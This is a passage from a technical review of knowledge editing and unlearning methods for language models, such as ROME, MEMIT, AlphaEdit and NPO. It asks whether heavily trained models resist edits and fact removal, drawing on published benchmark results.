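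### Editing many facts, and protecting the rest

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from the same group, edits thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't require each edit to succeed exactly. Instead it minimises

λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ holds keys whose outputs should stay the same, K₁ holds the keys of the edited facts and V₁ their new values. The setting λ controls how strongly the method protects the old outputs. The solution resembles ROME's, with C now computed from K₀:

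W′ − W = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact with C as the identity and a key of length 1, the edit achieves 1/(1 + λ) of the intended change. With λ = 0.25, that is 80%, and the edit also changes the output for a key with an overlap of 0.1 by 8% of the intended amount. Raising λ reduces this side effect here only by weakening the edit in the same proportion.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), tries to avoid that trade-off. It finds the directions that the preserved keys hardly use and allows changes only there. If P is the projection onto those directions, PK₀ is zero, so

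(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

for any change Δ. In practice, as Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *EvoEdit*, researchers estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and count a direction as unused if its weight in C falls below a threshold. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts that resemble the sample.

If longer training packed keys more densely, each method should work less well, but for different reasons. ROME would still succeed on the edited fact but change more of the other facts. MEMIT would also start to fail on large batches, because no matrix can send two nearly identical keys to very different values. AlphaEdit would have few unused directions left. If only a tenth of a key's length lies in those directions, the weights there have to change ten times as much to produce the same new value, which could damage any fact that the sample missed.

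### How crowded the keys are

Hu and colleagues calculated the spill fraction between 128 subjects at every layer of 11 models, including GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Most pairs had a fraction near zero, but every layer had exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J and three GPT-2 models, the fraction between two Russians, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, was above 0.95. Editing that layer to change one man's native language to French would change the other's too. Researchers normally edit later layers, where different pairs have high fractions.

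They compared models using kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are far from it. Kurtosis rose with size within each family, which they interpreted as weaker superposition in larger models. It was lower in Llama 2 than in the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. Llama 2 7B and Pythia-1B have nearly the same ratio of training tokens to parameters (286 and 300), so the ratio can't explain that difference. Kurtosis is also a doubtful measure of crowding because it depends on the shape of the distribution and not its width, so doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged.

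The amount of data MEMIT needs also suggests that Llama 2's keys are correlated. MEMIT's developers computed C from about 44 million tokens, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics card. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that about 32,000 tokens were enough for GPT-J, but Llama 2 7B needed a sample several times larger for MEMIT to work reliably. With small samples and small batches of edits, C could not be inverted because too many of the sampled keys pointed in similar directions.

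### The same edits on old and new models

Researchers usually test editing with CounterFact, a set of false facts to write into a model. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded questions. The score for related facts is the share of questions about similar subjects on which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one from the edit. A model whose knowledge has collapsed scores about 50% on all three measures.

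In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to each of eight models, in batches of 100. The table covers six of the models.

| Model | Success | Paraphrases | Related facts before | Related facts after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 12.0 |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% | 20.5 |
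| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 66.5% | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 88.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 |

Edits succeed about as often on Llama 3 8B as on GPT-J, but Llama 3 8B loses almost three times as many points on related facts. That difference fits the overtraining argument, but Qwen2.5-3B, which had the least damage in the table, does not. Alibaba puts Qwen2.5's training data at up to 18 trillion tokens, or nearly 6,000 per parameter if the 3-billion-parameter model saw all of it. That would be about three times Llama 3 8B's ratio. Key width doesn't explain the pattern either, because Llama 3 8B's keys have 14,336 entries, close to GPT-J's 16,384 and more than twice GPT2-XL's 6,400.

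Qwen2.5's weakness is paraphrases instead. With the same method and number of edits, Lyu and colleagues got a success rate of 99.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 79.8% on paraphrases and 82.7% on related facts. Edits to Qwen2.5 seem narrower than edits to Llama 3, so they disturb fewer related facts but also carry over to fewer rewordings of the question.

The measured damage also depends on which other facts the researcher checks. CounterFact's related questions ask about the same relation as the edit, so the edit is likely to change their answers too. ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, has control questions less closely related to the edits. Llama 3 8B scored 32% on those questions before 2,000 edits and 33% after.

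Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit failed on two other recent models. Phi-3 scored 49% after editing, but even before editing it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly the same probability where only one was right. A fault in the experimental setup seems more likely than a model with so little knowledge. Gemma 2 2B got the original facts right, but only 45% of the edits succeeded, and its score on related facts fell from 86% to 55%. They suspect a feature of Gemma 2's architecture, a normalisation step after each feed-forward part. This step rescales the edited output, whereas AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the output reaches the next layer unchanged.

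A model can also score well on edits even if its writing is damaged. In the same study, edited models produced incoherent text even when their success scores matched the original paper's. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and it is still unclear whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

### How much depends on the method

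*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) includes Llama 2 in its comparison. The researchers made 10,000 CounterFact edits to each model, again in batches of 100. Each cell gives the percentages for success, paraphrases and related facts, in that order. EMMET is a version of ROME that handles batches, and ENCORE is the paper's repaired version of MEMIT.

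| Method | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 79, 67, 52 | 95, 84, 56 | 85, 75, 49 |
| MEMIT | 94, 80, 58 | 81, 65, 61 | 50, 49, 51 |
| AlphaEdit | 89, 70, 56 | 61, 56, 54 | 73, 63, 53 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 96, 82, 60 | 84, 75, 63 | 88, 82, 57 |
| ENCORE | 93, 78, 60 | 93, 83, 60 | 89, 78, 60 |

Which model is hardest to edit depends on the editing method. With MEMIT, each generation seems harder to edit than the last, and Llama 3 seems unable to take 10,000 edits at all. But GPT2-XL has the lowest success rate with EMMET, and Llama 2 has the lowest with AlphaEdit. If the models' weights were simply becoming harder to edit, the order should not change this much.

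Much of the difference comes from the first step of an edit, the search for v*. In the unedited models, the correct answers to known facts had an average probability of 0.39 to 0.52. After EMMET, the edited answers had probabilities of 0.92 to 0.99, so the search had continued long after the new answer became the most likely one. Gupta and colleagues instead stopped the search as soon as this happened in every context it used. For AlphaEdit, this change alone narrowed the gap in success between the best and worst model from 27 points to 11. Replacing MEMIT with ENCORE narrowed the gap from 44 points to 4.

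Layer choice may account for more of the gap, since Datta and colleagues had far more success editing Gemma 3 at the best fixed layer than at the layer chosen using causal tracing. The studies behind the two tables didn't vary the layer this way, so they can't show whether editing a different layer would reduce the extra damage to related facts in Llama 3.

### Collapse after thousands of edits

MEMIT failed on Llama 3 8B because the outputs of the layers it edited came to outweigh those of the rest of the model. The norm (overall size) of the edited matrices grew with every batch of edits, and after 10,000 edits it was more than 10 times its original value. With AlphaEdit it roughly doubled. A transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers, so layers with larger weights have more influence on the final prediction. Before editing, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of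 the total size of all layer outputs. Afterwards it made up 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's five edited layers together made up 85%.

ENCORE combines early stopping with a penalty on the distance from the original weights, W₀:

μ‖W′ − W₀‖²

The penalty adds only one term, μI, to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. With both the penalty and early stopping, Llama 3 8B kept its scores on six general tests through all 10,000 edits, and the success rate of the edits rose from 50% to 89%. Early stopping alone reached 66%, and the penalty alone reached 86%.

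AlphaEdit has a different weakness, because it computes the protected directions only once, before the first edit. Lyu and colleagues retested the first 100 edits to Llama 3 8B after making 2,000 in total, and AlphaEdit's accuracy on them had fallen by 53 points. Their method, EvoEdit, adds the directions used by each new edit to the protected set, and its accuracy on the first 100 edits fell by only 2 points. After 10,000 edits, EvoEdit's success rate was 98%, compared with 67% for AlphaEdit.

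ENCORE and EvoEdit avoid the collapse even though they start with the same model and the same overlapping keys. This suggests that overlap is not the fundamental cause of the collapse, although Hu and colleagues call it the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Overlap is still a good explanation for the damage to related facts. After 10,000 edits, even the repaired methods score only 60% to 64% on those facts, compared with almost 90% for the unedited Llama 3 8B.

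Older models don't clearly withstand more edits. Suresh and Hariharan also extended AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits and found 48% success for GPT2-XL, whereas Gupta and colleagues report 89%. In Suresh and Hariharan's study, GPT-J's success rate fell to 48% after 5,000 edits and then returned to 98% after 10,000. Further editing is unlikely to restore thousands of lost facts to a collapsed model, so the measurement may be faulty, a possibility they leave open. General ability did fall most in Llama 3 8B, whose MMLU score dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. GPT-J lost less, although its scores on several of the tests were already low before editing.

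### Edits that come undone

How often an edited model reverts to the old answer depends on the editing method and on the text before the question. When Xie and colleagues put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question, Llama 3 8B gave that answer in 55% of their selected cases after editing with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. Without the summary, all three methods had a success rate of 100%. When a question that mentioned the old answer came first instead, the model reverted in 35% to 38% of cases.

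Attention heads in later layers cause only part of the reversion. The added text also weakened the new answer in the early layers, where the edit takes effect. AlphaEdit is designed to disturb the model less, which may also leave more of the pathway to the old answer intact and would explain its higher reversion rates. The study covers only Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show whether a lightly trained model would revert less often.

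Later fine-tuning can also erase edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits from ZsRE, then trained each model on commonsense reasoning. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the original weights.

| Model | Success after editing | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
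| GPT2-XL | 62% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 46% | 24% |

GPT-J retains its edits best, but GPT2-XL loses about as large a share as Llama 2, so retention does not decline steadily from older to newer models. Edits made with AlphaEdit were generally more fragile than those made with MEMIT. AlphaEdit uses directions that matter little to the model's other outputs, so fine-tuning can overwrite them with almost no effect on those outputs.

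Edited facts are also more fragile than facts from pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), Wen and Zhang compared both kinds in GPT-2 XL. Editing reduced the model's recall of pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and recall stayed there after fine-tuning. The model usually retained a smaller share of edited facts, and that share varied with the editing method. Results on Llama 3 8B were similar, which suggests that the fragility results from editing and is not specific to heavily trained models.

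Wen and Zhang protected the edits by fine-tuning only layers far above the edited one. When they trained only the last 8 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. But freezing only the edited layers doesn't reliably protect edits. When Cheng and colleagues did this in Llama 2, 72% of 100 AlphaEdit edits still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 98% when they fine-tuned every layer. They suggest that each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained.

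### New facts at later checkpoints of one run

All of these comparisons are between different models. The closest evidence from within a single training run comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), who studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B checkpoints in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They looked at the same feed-forward keys that ROME uses. A layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of W, and the entries of the key are the weights. They averaged the absolute value of each entry over 2,000 pieces of training text and converted the averages into shares, pᵢ. Knowledge entropy is the entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over all layers. It is high when the model uses many columns evenly and low when it relies on a few. If the model relies on fewer columns, new facts have to go into columns that old facts also use, much as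 premise 4 of the overtraining argument supposes.

Knowledge entropy fell slightly throughout training in both models. In OLMo-1B, the plotted totals over 16 layers all lie between roughly 143.3 and 143.9, so entropy fell by at most 0.04 per layer on average. The exponential of the entropy can be read as the effective number of columns in use, and it shrank by at most about 4% in an average layer, though by more in the last one.

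To test uptake, they trained checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs of invented facts. Some paragraphs appeared once and others ten times in different words. Uptake is the relative improvement in the log probability of the invented facts, and forgetting is the relative fall in scores on six general tests. The table shows results for OLMo-1B at two fine-tuning learning rates, 4 × 10⁻⁴ (high) and 1 × 10⁻⁴ (low).

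| Tokens per parameter | Uptake, high rate | Forgetting, high rate | Uptake, low rate | Forgetting, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,880 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 2,500 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the high learning rate, later checkpoints learned fewer new facts and forgot more old ones. At the low rate, later checkpoints learned almost as many new facts as earlier ones, and the final checkpoint learned more than it had at the high rate. So the late model could still learn new facts if the updates were small enough. Forgetting rose at both rates, as progressive sensitivity would predict. The last checkpoint also had the most decayed pretraining learning rate, so the token count may not be the cause.

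Kim and colleagues argue that falling entropy causes the decline, and one of their experiments partly supports this. When they scaled up the weights behind the least active half of the key entries in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less. But it still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar entropy, so something else had also changed. The correlation they report between entropy and uptake (0.94) adds little evidence, because any two quantities that decline steadily during training will correlate.

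Continued training on millions of tokens is also much less targeted than a ROME edit, and none of these editing studies applied ROME or MEMIT to successive checkpoints of one run. OLMo-1B's public checkpoints would make that possible. The researcher would have to recompute C for each checkpoint, because directions keep changing during training, and also tune the edit strength each time. With one fixed setting, late checkpoints could look uneditable only because the edits were too strong for them, as happened with the high learning rate.

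## Is knowledge in heavily trained models harder to remove?

Developers sometimes have to remove knowledge from a model, for instance when someone uses a legal right to have personal data erased. Unlearning methods try to remove the chosen knowledge (the forget set) and keep everything else (the retain set). They remove a fact less completely when the model has seen it often, which suggests that longer training makes removal harder. But longer training also adds rare facts, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the token budget's own effect by testing unlearning on successive checkpoints of a language model's pretraining.

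### A loss with two parts

The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by leaving the forget set out of training. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing model instead. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the loss they minimise as

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, L_retain is low when it still does well on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two. L_retain is usually the ordinary training loss or a penalty for changing the model's predictions. Methods differ mainly in L_forget.

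Gradient ascent lowers the log probability of the answer to be forgotten. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, the log probability is −0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is −4.6, and at 0.0001 it is −9.2. Because it has no lower limit, training keeps lowering it long after the answer has disappeared, which damages the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. As Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, explain, its gradient is proportional to

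σ(β log(p/p₀))

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ its probability before unlearning, β a setting and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β = 1, this factor starts at 0.5 and has fallen to about 0.01 once the answer is 100 times less probable. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer. Refusal training takes a different approach and teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

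### Suppressing an answer or deleting what lies behind it

A model can score well on this loss even if unlearning has only suppressed an answer and not deleted the underlying fact. For example, it might refuse to say where Marie Curie was born while its middle layers still encode "Warsaw", and then produce the answer when someone asks in another way.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) measure how much of a fact unlearning has erased by comparing three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a reference model that never saw the forget set. They copy the reference model's activations at one layer into the original and record how far the log probability of the answer falls. A large fall means that the original carries the fact at that layer and the reference doesn't. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations. If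 the reference causes falls of 2 and 1 nats at two layers, and the unlearned model causes falls of 0.5 and 1 nats at the same layers, respectively, unlearning has erased 1.5 of 3 nats, for a score of 0.5.

In a test on 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, half of which had trained on the forget set, the score separated the two halves almost perfectly (0.971, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Comparing the words of the models' answers with those of the correct answers reached only 0.722. However, computing the score requires a reference model, which is easy to make when the forget set comes from a small fine-tuning dataset but nearly impossible to make for a fact that Llama 3 8B learned in pretraining.

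Lee and colleagues also review earlier evidence on where the knowledge remains after unlearning. A 2024 study restored parts of unlearned models to their original state and found that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the last feed-forward layers activate their stored values, but not the values themselves. In the terms used for ROME, fine-tuning had changed the entries of the key but not the columns of the matrix W.

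Knowledge that survives in this way can be recovered. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tend either to damage the model broadly or to leave knowledge that a prompt can recover by putting more emphasis on the relevant words. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning methods on five models. They could often still recover the old knowledge by splitting the same text into different tokens. Preventing this changed more of the neighbouring facts.

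### Frequent facts leave more behind

Krishnan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did. About 1,670 of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, with the wording chosen anew each time. Over 100 passes, a rare person's biography appeared roughly 100 times and a frequent person's roughly 1,000 times. For half of the people, training also included questions and answers. By the end, the models could complete almost any biography, and they correctly answered about 80% of questions about people who had only biographies in the training data.

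The researchers then made the model unlearn the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer, for either the frequent or the rare group. They did not apply unlearning to the biographies themselves, so asking the model to complete a biography shows what information remains after the answers are suppressed.

With gradient ascent on the 20-million-parameter model, question accuracy fell below 20% for both groups, but the model that had unlearned the frequent group kept about 20 points more completion accuracy than the one that had unlearned the less frequent group. The gap appeared at every model size and also with SimNPO. It did not appear with refusal training, because the models learned to answer "I don't know" while losing almost no knowledge. Their completion accuracy stayed at or above 98% for both groups.

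Some of the apparent forgetting occurred because the model had partly lost the ability to answer questions, whoever they were about. Accuracy on questions about people outside both the forget and retain sets fell by 25 points, while completion of their biographies fell by only 10.

Crowding can't explain why frequent facts were harder to remove here, because the model had far more capacity than it needed. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of about 50 bits per person, 10,000 biographies contain half a million bits, and a 20-million-parameter model can hold about 40 million. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens the model's "belief" in a fact. Another possibility is that the frequent facts appeared in more wordings during training, which gave the model more ways to retrieve them. But *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that facts learned from paraphrased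 descriptions are easier to unlearn. The biography experiment increased both repetition and variety, which may have opposite effects on how hard a fact is to remove.

Krishnan and colleagues tested real facts using a version of OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They collected countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixed set of Wikipedia questions. They counted how often the two items in each pair appeared within 200 tokens of each other, then formed groups whose median counts differed by at least a factor of 100. They scored each unlearned model on reworded questions and on the probability it gave to "true" when shown the correct answer.

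For the same loss of general ability, the model kept more of the frequent facts than the rare ones. Sometimes its accuracy on reworded questions fell as far for frequent facts as for rare ones, but then its true-or-false score stayed above 99% of the original. Frequent facts also come up in more contexts, as the capital of France does compared with the capital of Palau, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of more connections.

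### From more exposures to longer training

For any one fact, training ten times as long means about ten times as many exposures, the same factor as in the biography experiment. In that sense a heavily trained model should hold on to Curie's birthplace more firmly than a lightly trained one. (Merullo and colleagues found that frequent facts are also easier to read from the activations, so the facts that are easiest to find may be the hardest to remove.)

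However, this result about frequency may not apply to training length. Krishnan and colleagues compared two groups of facts in the same model, and the frequent group had both more exposures and a larger share of the training text. A longer run raises the exposures but leaves the share unchanged, so it would make no difference if a fact is hard to remove because of its share. One set of runs could keep the exposures to a group of biographies fixed while adding other text, and another could increase all the text in proportion. Repeating both sets at two model sizes would separate the effects of frequency, token budget and model size.

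Longer training also changes which facts a model knows. Suppose a model learns a fact after 100 exposures, and that 1,000 facts appear at least once per 10 million tokens, 10,000 at least once per 100 million, and 100,000 at least once per billion.

| Training tokens | Facts known (100 exposures or more) | Facts seen 1,000 times or more | Share seen 1,000 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
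| 100 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

Longer training entrenches every fact the model would have learned in a shorter run. But the average entrenchment of all the facts it knows does not rise, because the model also learns rare facts that are less entrenched. Once the model has no room for new facts, the average rises too.

Whether heavy training makes knowledge harder to remove depends on the knowledge. A private person's address is probably rare in the training text, so a lightly trained model may never have learned it, and a heavily trained one may have barely learned it. In that case, longer training creates the need for removal, but the removal itself may be fairly easy. Removing a famous novel or a widely described technique may be harder.

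How often knowledge appears in training data doesn't always predict whether it survives removal. *ShadowBench* (2026) used NPO to remove well-known and lesser-known entities from Qwen3-8B, then tested the knowledge indirectly. Accuracy was still 37% to 79% for well-known entities and 60% to 90% for lesser-known ones. In two of three subject areas, more knowledge leaked about the lesser-known entity. By contrast, *GONE* (2026) reports that commonsense relations are harder to remove from Llama 3 8B than specific facts from Wikidata, as we'd expect if frequent and widely used knowledge is hardest to remove.

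### Connected facts can be easier to remove

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already found, in simpler models, that unlearning is harder when the model has memorised the forget set more strongly and when the forget and retain sets are more entangled. The finding about entanglement is close to premise 4 of the overtraining argument, that overlap makes changes spill over.

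In language models, whether well-connected facts are harder to remove depends on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored the connectedness of questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how many people and things each question mentions and how close these are to the subject's central figures. Before unlearning, models answered better-connected questions more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that overwrites the answers with generic text, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive.

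Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared weights. A well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. If this is right, overlap among the facts to be removed helps removal, while overlap with the retain set does harm. To test this directly, they rewrote questions to name more connected people or things, and recall moved in the predicted direction for each method. This test is less convincing because naming more people also gives the model more clues.

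The reversal appeared in all four models tested, and the choice of method affected the results more than the choice of model. The four included Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose ratios of training tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 12.

How hard knowledge is to remove may also depend on the path an answer takes through the network. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) found that easily removed examples rely on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while harder ones rely on longer pathways that run closer to the output. Hakimi and colleagues found that the number of attention heads involved in recall nearly quadrupled during OLMo-7B's training. If the pathways also grow longer, removal could become harder with training, but nobody has tested this.

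### Pretrained knowledge and knowledge added later

Most unlearning benchmarks use invented facts. In TOFU, the best known, researchers fine-tune a model on profiles of fictitious authors and then try to remove some of those profiles. This lets them fully control what the model has seen, but it may make removal look easier than it is.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) compared removing knowledge added by fine-tuning with removing knowledge the model already had. The model was LLaVA-1.5 13B, which takes images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100 fictional people and then removed 50 of them. In a separate test, they removed 20 real celebrities whom the model already recognised. Removing the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

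The true gap may be smaller, because the forget set has only twenty people and the researchers report using LoRA for the fictional people but not for the celebrities. Which weights are updated can greatly affect the damage. Gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when Kawakami and colleagues updated the language model together with the part that connects it to the image encoder, and to 48.8 when they updated the language model alone.

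A more closely matched comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then ran NPO with identical settings on each. Fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly in LLaVA-1.5 7B and the newer Qwen3-VL 8B.

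They also prove that the two cases differ in principle. Anyone who still has the weights from before fine-tuning can remove a fine-tuned fact at no cost by going back to them. For pretrained knowledge, under certain assumptions, the loss of other knowledge is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here γ is how far the score on the target must fall, and K limits how fast that score can change as the weights move, so the weights must move at least γ/K. The bound follows from the same reasoning as the curvature formula for edits, with μ as the curvature and ε₀ as a small remaining slope. If γ is 0.5, K is 5, μ is 10 and ε₀ is zero, the weights must move at least 0.1 and the loss rises by at least 0.05.

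Doubling the curvature μ to 20 doubles this minimum harm, but it returns to 0.05 if K² also doubles. Longer training therefore raises the minimum only if μ grows faster than K², the square of the model's responsiveness to change. The bound also assumes that moving the weights in any direction harms other knowledge. AlphaEdit and similar methods search for directions that don't.

This doesn't show that overtraining matters, because compute-optimal models have pretrained knowledge too, but it does limit what the usual benchmarks can reveal about overtraining. A model sees TOFU's invented authors the same few times during fine-tuning whether the base model trained on 20 tokens per parameter or 2,000. Comparing old and new models on TOFU can therefore detect more fragile weights, but not whether training on trillions of tokens has made a fact harder to remove.

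The best removal method may also depend on whether the model learned the knowledge in pretraining or fine-tuning. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that editing methods were better at removing pretrained knowledge, while basic unlearning methods were better at removing fine-tuned knowledge. Both kinds of method sometimes left the model unusable.

Pretrained facts aren't always hard to remove, if suppressing them is enough. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shifts the model's activations on forget-set questions toward those it produces when it declines to answer, and trains one feed-forward matrix to make the shift permanent. When individual facts were targeted, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, the models' answers contained none of the words of the correct answer. On other facts, the overlap with the correct answers was about 0.98 out of 1 in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, and 0.86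 in Gemma 7B. The method leaves all other layers unchanged, so it redirects the answer and probably deletes very little.

### Larger models are not simply harder

Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In the biography experiment, larger models suppressed the answers more effectively but kept more of the completions. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on a text, then used two methods to remove it. Larger models retained about the same traces of the text as smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities.

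The difference may come from the tests. Di Gennaro and colleagues looked for verbatim copies and for answers to reworded prompts, which are close to what unlearning had trained the model against. Completing a biography is less similar to the questions that Krishnan and colleagues used for unlearning, so it can expose knowledge that reworded questions miss.

Model size also varies with overtraining in both studies. The biography models all trained on the same text, so the smallest, with 20 million parameters, had about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. If that ratio were what made deletion hard, the smallest model should have retained the most knowledge after its answers were suppressed, but it retained less than the largest.

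### Removing features with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher can suppress the features that carry unwanted knowledge instead of changing the model's weights. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, did this for TOFU's invented authors in three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were on one author than on the authors to be retained, and selected the top 50 to 500. Whenever the model ran, they reduced the most specific feature to about 2% of its value and the other selected features by less.

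The measure, selectivity, is the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set. A value of 1 means that the method raises loss equally on both.

| Model | Dictionary of about 4,000 | About 16,000 | About 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Knowledge in GPT-2 large looks inseparable from everything around it when the SAE has the smallest dictionary, but is among the easiest to isolate when the SAE has the largest. The model is the same in both cases, so a poor result with one SAE is weak evidence of how entangled the model's knowledge is.

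Dictionary size matters because it affects how many features the forget and retain sets share. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the features active on each set fell from 0.94 with the smallest dictionary to 0.33 with the largest, where 1 means that both sets activate the same features. In GPT-2 small, the overlap stayed at 0.96.

Overtraining doesn't explain the pattern well. Llama 3.2 1B is far more heavily trained than the GPT-2 models, yet it has the highest selectivity with the largest dictionary. Width is a more likely reason, since Llama's activations have 2,048 dimensions, compared with 768 for GPT-2 small. But the models learned these facts in fine-tuning, and the average loss on an author's profile doesn't show what happens to a single rare fact from pretraining. The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone can recover it by running the model without the SAE.

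### Across checkpoints and generations

The closest thing to a test of unlearning at different stages of training comes from image classifiers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compares networks from before and after grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. Unlearning became steadily harder during ordinary training, but easier after the jump. One unlearning method, applied to a ResNet, reduced accuracy on the examples to be forgotten from 86% to 85% before grokking and from 100% to 79% after it, although in the later network it also reduced accuracy on the retained examples by 10 points.

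Before grokking, the gradients from forget and retain examples pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but afterwards the similarity was 0.43. Longer training had made the examples less entangled, contrary to what premise 2 would suggest. But these networks overfit first and reorganised later, and heavily trained language models don't normally go through an overfitting phase.

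Liang and Li also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU for 100 passes. They compared examples the model had learned by pass 20 with examples it learned later. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a measure of how much text an attacker could extract fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early examples and only to 0.518 for the late ones. The early examples were easier to remove even though training continued for at least 80 passes after the model learned them. However, they may have been more predictable from the start, and fine-tuning on a small dataset is a poor stand-in for pretraining.

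The one relevant comparison within a language model's pretraining measures passive forgetting rather than deliberate removal. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts at OLMo-1B checkpoints and tracked how quickly they faded as ordinary training continued. For facts repeated in the same words, the decay constant for verbatim recall was 0.24 both at about 490 billion tokens (410 per parameter) and at 1.5 trillion (1,250 per parameter). For facts inserted in varied wording, it fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22. New facts therefore did not fade faster at the later checkpoint. This is only weak evidence about older facts, which training had reinforced all along.

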